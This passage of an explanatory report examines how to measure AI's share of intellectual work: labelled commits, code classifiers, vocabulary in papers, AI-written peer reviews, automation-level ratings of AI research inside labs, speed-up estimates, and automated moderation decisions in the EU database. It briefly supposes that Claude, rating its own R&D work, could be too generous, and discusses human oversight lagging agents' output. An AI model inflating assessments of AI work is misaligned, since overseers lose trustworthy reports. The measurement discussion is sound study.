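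All these methods measure who wrote the text, but the writer may not have done most of the thinking, as in the earlier example of the builder's invoice.

### Labels and editor logs

Programmers keep each project in a *repository* and save their changes in batches called *commits*, each with a short description. To change a shared project, they usually submit a *pull request*, a bundle of commits that someone else can review before merging it into the project.

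Many AI tools sign their commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for commits from a tool's own account, standard phrases in commit descriptions, tool names added to a developer's name, and configuration files with instructions for a tool. A hand check of 495 matches found some false ones, including commits by people named Claude. In the newest data, which run to April 2026, all the sampled commits from tools' own accounts were genuine, as were 91% of those found by a phrase and 87% of those found by a name.

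Missed commits are a bigger problem than false matches. In data up to autumn 2025, searching for the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, found 28,154 commits. Adding the standard phrases to the search found 850,157, about 30 times as many. The phrases were less reliable in this older data, where only 75% of the sampled matches across all tools were genuine. If that rate held for Claude Code, the combined search still found about 23 times as many genuine commits as the account search alone. The number of additional commits that carry no trace is unknown.

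Labels can also disappear when developers merge code. OpenAI's Codex usually submits pull requests, and developers often compress each one into a single new commit without the tool's signature. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits by Codex, while a separate census found 814,522 of its pull requests. For Claude Code, they found 850,157 commits, while the census found only 5,137 pull requests. The two counts cover somewhat different periods, but not different enough to explain why Codex leads in pull requests and Claude Code leads in commits.

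Companies can avoid some of these gaps by using logs from their programmers' editing software, which record how many lines an AI suggested and how many the programmer accepted. But programmers often rewrite code after accepting it, so the logs can overstate the AI's share. Suppose a programmer accepts 100 lines from an AI, deletes 60 of them and types 40 new ones. The AI's share is 71% according to the log (100 of 140 lines), but 50% of the lines that remain (40 of 80). If the commit has an AI label, a count of labelled commits treats the share as 100%.

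### Classifiers

A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into categories, here code written by people and code written by AI. It can detect AI code that a developer has pasted in under their own name, because the code doesn't have to be labeled as AI-written. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each do one job.

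They started mostly with functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned to tell human code from AI code by comparing the two versions of each function. The researchers then tested it on functions it had not seen. Given one random AI function and one random human function, it rated the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

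The classifier still gets many individual functions wrong, but one can correct for this when estimating a share across a large number of them:

AI share = (fraction flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written functions that the classifier wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the fraction of AI-written functions that it correctly flags. If these rates are 10% and 90%, and the classifier flags 33% of all functions, the estimated AI share is (33 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or about 29%.

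This correction works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on real code as in testing. If it catches only 70% of AI code because of heavy editing, it will flag about 27% of functions, and the formula will give 22% although the true share is still 29%. If people instead start writing more like AI and the false-positive rate rises to 15%, the formula will give 33%. Daniotti and co-authors found somewhat lower accuracy on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI, which would make their estimates too low.

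In the version published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) applied the classifier to 5 million functions. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024, compared with 23% to 24% in France and Germany and 20% in India. These estimates cover only public projects, and only functions in which a developer changed more than 80% of the lines, so they leave out small repairs to existing code.

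Newer figures based on labels can be lower than this, even though AI use has grown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests to more than 2,000 public repositories for AI research and development by mid-2026. AI developers are unlikely to have used AI less in 2026 than ordinary Python programmers did in 2024. Missing labels probably explain most of the gap, although some of it may come from comparing pull requests with functions.

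### What the companies' percentages count

Google has said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code in October 2024, half in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), the first figure refers to code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed and accepted. This description doesn't specify whether Google measured characters, lines or whole changes. It also doesn't distinguish between AI finishing a line that an engineer had begun and AI writing a program from a one-sentence request. The threefold rise is therefore good evidence that AI writes more of Google's code, but it doesn't show that the amount of thinking engineers do has fallen to a third.

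Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code became available in February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not people. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

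Neither company's percentage shows whether people are writing less code than before. If the total amount of new code tripled, Google's AI share could rise from 25% to 75% while its engineers wrote as much code as before. Researchers also need to know how the total has changed to tell whether AI has replaced human writing or added to it.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything the engineer merged per day in 2024. Code not traced to Claude would have fallen below the 2024 total only if Claude's share were above 87.5%. Most of Claude's code therefore seems to add to what people wrote before.

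The opposite seems to have happened at a medium-sized software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). By April 2026, pull requests per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of them had the company's AI label. The unlabelled 10% equalled only about a fifth of the earlier number of pull requests per developer.

The table sets output before AI at 100 in each case. The figures for US Python developers are based on Daniotti and co-authors' estimate that a 29% AI share goes with a 3.6% rise in commits, and on the assumption that the number of functions rose by the same proportion.

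| Case | Unit | Total with AI | Attributed to AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Python developers, end of 2024 | Functions | 104 | 30 | 74 |
| He and colleagues' company, April 2026 | Pull requests | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Lines of code | 800 | 640 | 160 |

AI's share is similar in the last two rows, at 90% and 80%, but unassisted work fell sharply in one company and may have risen in the other. Some of this contrast may come from the difference in units. A pull request gets the AI label whether AI wrote every line or only a few, while Anthropic attributes individual lines. AI may also use more lines than a person would for the same job, which would inflate both Anthropic's total and Claude's share of it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

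Some of the added code is new work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years.

### Claude Code's share of GitHub

It is easy to pair a numerator with the wrong total, as a widely repeated set of figures for GitHub does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub handles 275 million commits a week and that Claude Code makes 2.6 million a week, or 4.5% of all public commits. But 2.6 million is 0.9% of 275 million, so the 4.5% can't be a share of that total.

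Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reports an analysis by Paul Kinlan that counted only public commits. In the week of 16 March 2026, Claude Code made 2.6 million of 57.8 million commits, or 4.5%. Six months earlier it had made 180,000 of 27.7 million, or 0.7%.

The 275 million figure comes from Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, whom the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in April. Daigle was describing activity on the whole platform and did not say whether he counted private repositories, where companies keep most of their code. He probably did, since the total is almost five times the number of public commits.

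If so, neither percentage is Claude Code's share of all commits. The 0.9% is a minimum, because the 2.6 million commits exclude Claude Code's private commits while the 275 million include everyone's. If Claude Code were as common in private repositories as in public ones, it would make about 12 million commits a week. It could well be more common there, because companies pay for most of the heavy use of coding tools.

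Daigle's comparison with the previous year has a similar problem. He said that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025, an average of 19 million a week, but Kinlan counted 27.7 million in public repositories alone in one week of that year. The 1 billion may be rounded from the 986 million "code pushes" in GitHub's annual report. A push is an upload that can contain several commits. The apparent 14-fold growth from 19 million to 275 million a week may therefore come partly from a change in what GitHub counted. By comparison, public commits only doubled between September 2025 and March 2026.

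Even the number of Claude Code's public commits is uncertain. Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 between December 2025 and April 2026, about 40,000 a week, while Kinlan's count for one week in March is more than 60 times as high. They removed copied projects and estimate that their data are missing 15% to 46% of recent commits, but the missing commits explain less than a twofold difference. Their finding that AI made 6.7% of commits in March 2026 does little to support Kinlan's similar figure of 4.5%, because their total includes only projects with at least one AI commit.

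A commit is a poor unit of work because the amount of work in one varies. The coding service Replit automatically commits the code its AI generates, while a person may save a whole day's work in one commit. If a tool began to commit every ten minutes instead of every hour, its share of commits would rise even if it wrote no more code.

### Scientific papers and peer reviews

Papers rarely have reliable labels showing whether AI helped write them, so researchers look for changes in vocabulary. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, words such as "delves" and "underscores" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) used these increases to estimate how many abstracts AI had helped to write.

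They first calculated the fraction of abstracts that contained each word in each year. They then extended the trend from before ChatGPT to find how common the word should have been in 2024:

expected fraction in 2024 = fraction in 2022 + 2 × (fraction in 2022 − fraction in 2021)

excess = actual fraction in 2024 − expected fraction

For example, if a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, it would appear in 1.3% in 2024 if the trend continued. If it appeared in 4.3% instead, the excess is 3 percentage points, which suggests that AI helped with at least 3% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list raises this minimum, because different abstracts contain different telltale words. Each abstract counts once, however many of the words it contains.

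The result is a minimum because some abstracts that AI helped to write contain none of the listed words. The classifier formula applies here if we treat an abstract with a listed word as flagged. The false-positive rate is then the fraction of abstracts expected to contain a listed word without AI, and the detection rate is the fraction of AI-assisted abstracts that contain one. Suppose 15% of abstracts would contain a listed word without AI, and 28.5% actually do. The excess is 13.5 points. If every AI-assisted abstract contained a listed word, the AI share would be 13.5 ÷ (100 − 15), or 16%. If only 60% did, it would be 13.5 ÷ (60 − 15), or 30%. Since the detection rate is unknown, Kobak and his co-authors report only the excess.

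"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of those from 2024, and at least 40% in some groups of papers. The estimate doesn't distinguish between abstracts whose English ChatGPT corrected and abstracts it wrote from scratch.

This method can easily miss AI text if an author deletes the telltale words. Many authors now know these words, and newer models tend to use different ones, so a fixed list detects less AI writing each year. The method can also attribute human writing to AI, because people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary.

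*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the mix of words in papers with the mixes in known human and AI text. It estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of the text of computer science papers by September 2024, and a much lower share in mathematics. These are shares of text rather than of papers, so they are not directly comparable with Kobak and his co-authors' 13.5%.

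AI-written peer reviews raise a more serious question about who is doing the thinking, because a review is supposed to contain an expert's judgment. An earlier study, also led by Liang, estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025, Pangram Labs classified 21% of about 75,800 reviews for the AI conference ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from reporting high rates. AI researchers are also probably more inclined than most scientists to use AI for reviewing.

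Even a perfect detector of AI text could not show whether the reviewer or an AI judged the paper. One reviewer might read the paper, list its faults in rough notes and have an AI turn them into paragraphs, while another might upload the paper and submit whatever the AI writes. The detector would label both reviews as AI text. AI text in a paper likewise doesn't show who did the research, so some researchers instead rate who led each part of a project.

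### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how far AI's effects reach beyond writing code into the later stages of making software. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI.

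The study covers tools that complete lines as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all of them. The last column is the fraction of output that would not exist without AI, calculated as 1 − 1/multiple.

| Output | Multiple of output without AI | Fraction that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
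| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

AI accounts for 94% of these developers' lines of code but only 23% of their *releases*, which are packaged versions of a program that are ready for people to use.

Demirer and his co-authors attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes, decide what to include and prepare a release, and faster coding does little to speed up these steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage, so extra code is a poor substitute for that effort.

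Another possible explanation is that each release contains more, since lines of code per release rose about 13-fold. If a developer used to publish one new feature at a time and now publishes five, counting releases understates the gain. But the extra lines could be padding, and the study does not directly measure software quality.

Usage data suggest that much of the extra software has not reached many people. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. These apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own staff, which could still be useful.

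In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company reached this target in the tenth month. Data from 802 developers show that the added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so the increase in coding seems real rather than a result of developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Working longer explains at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers cannot determine exactly how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools.

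With the additional code, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, so the lighter reviewing had not led to an obvious rise in faults. In the public AI repositories, comments per pull request fell to 36% of their early 2024 rate where there was evidence of AI use, and to 46% where there was none. Because comments fell sharply in both groups, reviewers may have had less time for all code, not just AI code.

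Reviewing code is cognitive work too, but none of the shares of code written include it. Automated accounts made about 38% of the review entries at He and colleagues' company between January 2024 and April 2026. Some of these accounts only run routine checks, so AI's share over the period was lower. But by the end of the period, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did.

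## Rating how much of a research project AI carried out

Some of the most important thinking in a research project leaves hardly any text to count. Choosing the question, noticing that a result looks too good to be true, and deciding whether to spend another month on it may each appear in the records as one line in a chat channel, beside thousands of lines of code for the experiment. When Anthropic describes how it builds a model, it separates research from engineering, which includes writing code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. The company attributes 80% of merged code to Claude, but that figure mostly measures engineering.

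To include the rest, someone has to judge how much of it AI did. This rater lists the project's tasks, rates AI's part in each on a scale, weights the tasks, and adds up the weighted ratings. Other raters then check a sample of the ratings.

### A task list and a scale

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a list of tasks and a scale for the work of developing AI. The government's O*NET database is too coarse for this because the first of its 15 tasks for computer research scientists, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

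Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, consists of monitoring training runs and tests in progress, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service to customers stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also tried to divide work more finely where researchers need taste, such as in deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have taste.

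Epoch AI then gave each task one of six automation levels, from AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
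| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI made the ratings itself and calls them quite subjective. It also warns that the list describes how people do research. For instance, AI systems might not need a memo summarizing the main findings if they had another way to inform each other.

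Suppose a team at an AI company wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from its training data improves a model. The hours are how long each task would take without AI.

| Task | Hours | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 4 | AL1 |
| Design the experiment | 16 | AL3 |
| Write the code | 80 | AL4 |
| Run and monitor the training | 40 | AL3 |
| Analyse the results | 30 | AL3 |
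| Write the report | 20 | AL4 |
| Judge whether the result holds | 10 | AL2 |

AI leads two of the seven tasks, or 29%, but those two would take half the hours. The team's manager might instead give half the weight to choosing the question and judging the result, because a mistake in either would waste the rest of the work. If the other five tasks share the remaining weight in proportion to their hours, AI leads 27% of the project.

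Averaging the levels would not help much, because they only rank the tasks. AL4 does not mean twice as much AI as AL2, and the step from AL3 to AL4 may be much bigger than the step from AL1 to AL2. A study could instead report how much of the work is at or above a certain level.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic rated how much of its own research AI carried out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI performs (the R&D Automation Index), how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

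According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

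Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would require an AI to find a problem, devise a solution, and build, test and deploy it with no human involvement. If the 378 detailed headings had equal weight, Claude would have led about 98 in August and at most three in February.

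A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks like a sudden handover, but a small change can produce it if many tasks were already close to AL4. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks of equal weight, and its raters assign AL4 whenever AI does at least 80% of the steps. (The real scale has no such cut-off, but its raters still have to draw a line somewhere.)

| Number of tasks | AI's part in February | AI's part in August | Level |
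|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | AL4 both times |
| 25 | 78% | 82% | AL3, then AL4 |
| 65 | 60% | 60% | AL3 both times |
| 9 | 30% | 30% | AL2 both times |

The share of tasks at AL4 rises from 1% to 26%, while AI's share of the steps rises only from 62% to 63%. The AL4 share can also stay the same when AI's share of the work changes a lot. For example, it would not change if AI's part in the 65 middle tasks went from 60% to 78%, although AI would then do about 12 percentage points more of the lab's work.

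This makes the index risky to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might have nearly automated it by the end of that year. Suppose AI's part in the invented lab's 65 middle tasks now grows by four points every six months. The AL4 share would stay at 26% for almost two and a half years and then jump to 91%. Anthropic's tasks are surely spread more evenly, so its index would move more smoothly, but how fast it moves over six months still depends on how many tasks were near the AL4 threshold.

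Still, people have different roles at the two levels. At AL3 they make the decisions as the work proceeds, while at AL4 they ask for a result and then supervise. A shift of a quarter of the work from AL3 to AL4 therefore matters even if Claude does only slightly more of the steps.

**Claude as the rater.** Having Claude assign the levels makes it affordable to rate thousands of tasks, but a model could be too generous about work that a similar model did, or too harsh. To find out, Anthropic could have people rate a sample without seeing Claude's answers. Suppose a person and Claude rate the same 100 tasks, each puts 26 of them at AL4, and they agree about 86 of the 100. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters who picked their 26 tasks at random would agree about 62 of them on average. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

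kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

The agreement score here is about 0.6, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The person would agree with Claude on only 19 of the 26 tasks that Claude rated AL4.

The index started below 1% in February, which would be unlikely if Claude often mistook lower levels for AL4. But mistakes may be more common now if more tasks are close to the threshold for AL4.

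A rater who works from Slack and documents may overestimate AI's share of a project. An agent usually logs everything it does, while two researchers can settle the project's direction over lunch and write nothing down.

The index also covers only one company, Anthropic, which sells Claude and whose chief executive has called for slower AI development. A high figure helps the company market Claude and supports the call for a slowdown. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the ratings. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like these from inside the company. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index. Their results would be comparable only if they used similar tasks, weights and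 raters.

### When the work fails

OpenAI made a similar claim that month, using a job title instead of a percentage. It announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help, according to the news site Help Net Security. This does not rule out AL4, because people at that level correct the AI as it works. But the figure covers only successful tasks, and a claim about an automated intern is hard to judge without knowing how many failed. If 60 out of 100 such tasks succeeded and 55% of those needed help, the AI would have completed 27 by itself.

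Failure matters even more in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, and a rater would have put most of the hours in these projects at AL4 or AL5. But the papers' original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both results.

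Two case studies can't show how often this happens, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the case studies do show that a rating of who did the work needs to come with a record of how much of it passed review. If an agent leads ten projects and people discard eight, AI has led most of the effort but may have contributed little to what the lab learned.

### Measures that need no ratings

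*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, because no single one tracks automation perfectly. Some are tests of what AI could do or surveys of staff. Others come from a company's accounts and records, so they don't require anyone to judge whether a task is at AL3 or AL4.

One measure is capital's share of research spending, defined as spending on computing power divided by all spending on AI research and development. A rising share could mean that a company is replacing researchers with machines, or that it is training bigger models. Suppose a lab spends 600 million dollars a year on research staff and 1.4 billion on computing, of which 100 million runs the agents that help with research. Capital's share is 70%. If the lab doubles the other 1.3 billion and changes nothing else, the share rises to 82%, although AI does no more of the research than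 before.

Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies track how they divide their computing power among research activities, which would deal with this problem. Automation should increase the computing power used to run models inside the company. In the invented lab, agents account for 14% of combined spending on agents and staff, and doubling the training budget doesn't change that share. Like any share of cost, this measure would understate the work of cheap agents.

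Anthropic has published a little of this breakdown. According to Mint, in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work, while safety work made up about 12% of the AI-driven part of that research. Agents may therefore be doing a larger share of the work in safety research than in other research, but computing power is a poor measure of the total effort there. IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs much less computing power than training does.

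Of the 14 metrics, researchers' time may be the most informative about AI's share of the work, because it shows what people still do. Chan and colleagues envisage software that automatically records how researchers divide their day. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 5 hours checking results, and now spends 4 hours writing code and 18 hours checking what agents have written. Total human work has fallen only from 25 hours to 22, but most of it is now oversight. If the checking then fell to 3 hours while the agents' output kept growing, the log would show that people were no longer keeping up with the agents' work well before anyone found a serious mistake. The software would have to protect researchers' privacy, and it would record only how long a person spends checking, not how well they check.

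A count of researchers is easier to obtain but harder to interpret. A drop in the count would suggest automation, but a company with fast-growing revenue can automate a lot of work and still hire more people every month.

### Measuring speed instead of share

The speed of AI research may matter more than who does it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, defines automating AI research as any use of AI that speeds it up. An AI that led 90% of the tasks without producing results any sooner would not count as automating the research under this definition.

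At Anthropic, the speed of work did not obviously rise with the share done by AI. In August 2026, when the index stood at 26%, the company publicly reported that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above twofold.

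Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is mainly a combined score on many benchmarks, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

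The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing them gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

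Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

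In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

**From speed to share.** A speed-up can be used to estimate how much progress depends on AI. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2, so Anthropic would lose 40% of its current progress without AI. The true figure is probably higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. But Anthropic would also lose nearly all of its progress without its researchers, since no measured work is at AL5. As with the builder's invoice, the two losses add up to more than 100%, so the 40% is not AI's share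 of the credit.

The AL4 figure by itself is too small to explain a doubling. Suppose the index's percentages are shares of working time. If the 26% of work at AL4 took people no time and everything else stayed the same, they would still have 74% of their old work and could go at most 1.35 times as fast. Suppose instead that people need a tenth of the old time for the work at AL4, half for another 65% at AL3, and all of it for the remaining 9%. They then need 44% of the old time and can go about 2.3 times as fast, and AL3 accounts for more of the saving than AL4 does. This fits thezvi's report that Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up the research mainly by assisting people, not by making contributions entirely on its own. Tracking only the 26% would therefore miss much of what AI is doing for the company.

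Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures AI's help by how much faster the staff would have to work without AI to make the same progress. This figure can be much larger than the overall speedup, because researchers spend part of a project waiting for experiments to run.

Suppose a project takes ten days, six for human work and four for a training run. AI cuts the human work to a day and a half, so the project takes five and a half days. The project goes 1.8 times as fast overall, but without AI the staff would have had to work four times as fast to finish in the same time.

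The distinction helps make sense of a surprising number in METR's assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In the ten-day project, a 12-fold gain would cut the human work to half a day and the whole project to four and a half days, which is 2.2 times the old pace. So if waiting takes up nearly half of a typical project, staff could be 12 times as productive while the company's pace only doubles.

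The figure of 12 is weak evidence, though, because it comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions, and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. People may also count work they would never have done without AI. An engineer who has agents run 12 analyses where one would do might feel 12 times as productive, but by Greenblatt's measure the gain is only what the extra analyses added to the result. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, so even specialists find this hard to predict.

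OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes tracking the models instead of the researchers. It recommends that developers publish their models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text kept out of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If companies agreed on a common test set, anyone could see whether the pace of progress was changing without interviewing staff or reading their Slack messages. However, perplexity could fall faster because of better ideas, more chips or more work by AI, and the curve would look the same whether people or agents had found the improvements.

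## Counting decisions made by machines

Ratings of research tasks show how much AI does inside a few companies. Machines also make decisions about people outside those companies, such as whether a post stays online or a loan application succeeds. Anyone counting these decisions has to define what a single decision is.

### What counts as one decision

Google says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, while the US Supreme Court decides about 60 argued cases a year. If each blocked message and each judgment counts as one decision, machines make practically all the decisions in this comparison.

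Decisions by AI agents are harder to count because researchers can divide the same work in several ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study that measures agents' activity in tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as a web search), work steps and sessions. If a traveller asks an agent to book a flight, it might run 40 searches, open 25 pages, compare 300 fares and buy one ticket. A researcher could count this as one decision, 66 tool calls, or 300 decisions to accept or reject a fare.

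A usable definition of a decision is a selection among options that changes what happens to someone, recorded when it takes effect. Under this definition, booking the flight is one decision, because the traveller's plans and bank balance change only when the agent buys the ticket. The searches are also cognitive work, but they should be counted in tokens or hours. Likewise, the imaginary claims office makes 10,000 decisions a month, however many programs handle each claim.

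Under this definition, leaving a post online is a decision if the system could have removed it, because the author would then have lost the post. Setting a rule is also a decision, as when Allianz chose which claims to automate. A count of claims would not include that choice, so rules need a separate count.

### The EU's record of content moderation

The best public record comes from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that regulates online platforms. According to the European Commission, platforms that remove or restrict a user's content must tell the user and explain why. They also send each explanation, called a *statement of reasons*, to a public database that opened in September 2023.

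The database comes close to the definition above, because each statement records a restriction that a platform has imposed on someone. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) lists the database's main fields. A platform states the type of content, such as text, video or a product, and the action it took, such as removing the content or suspending the account. It also states whether automated means found the content and whether the decision was "not automated", "partially automated" or "fully automated".

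In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements on decisions by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions, about 9 million a day, as fully automated.

Most of these decisions have little to do with public debate. A few marketplaces dominate the totals, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a website that summarises the records. At 300 million a month, Google Shopping would account for almost half of all statements. Social media's share is much smaller. Eight large social platforms filed 24% of the statements in the database's first 100 days, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023).

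The database also leaves out every decision to let something stay online. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had a recall of 52%, meaning it caught about half of the content that broke the rules. The other half produced no statements, although under the definition above, a machine that examined a post and left it up also made a decision.

**Faults in the reporting.** *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements that the eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that the same platforms publish about their moderation. The European Commission had recently aligned the categories in the two sources so that people could check one against the other.

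| Platform | Statements | Marking in the database | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 237 million | None fully automated | Their summary reports show extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Little; its summary report gives a similar level of automation |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | Its summary report shows very high levels of full automation |
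| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all not automated | It acted on almost all the content the day it appeared, which is implausible for manual work |

TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up 24% of the eight platforms' statements. If all of Facebook's and Instagram's decisions were really fully automated too, the share would be at least 62%, and adding Pinterest's partially automated decisions would raise it to 89%. The true share is probably between 24% and 89%, but the database can't show where.

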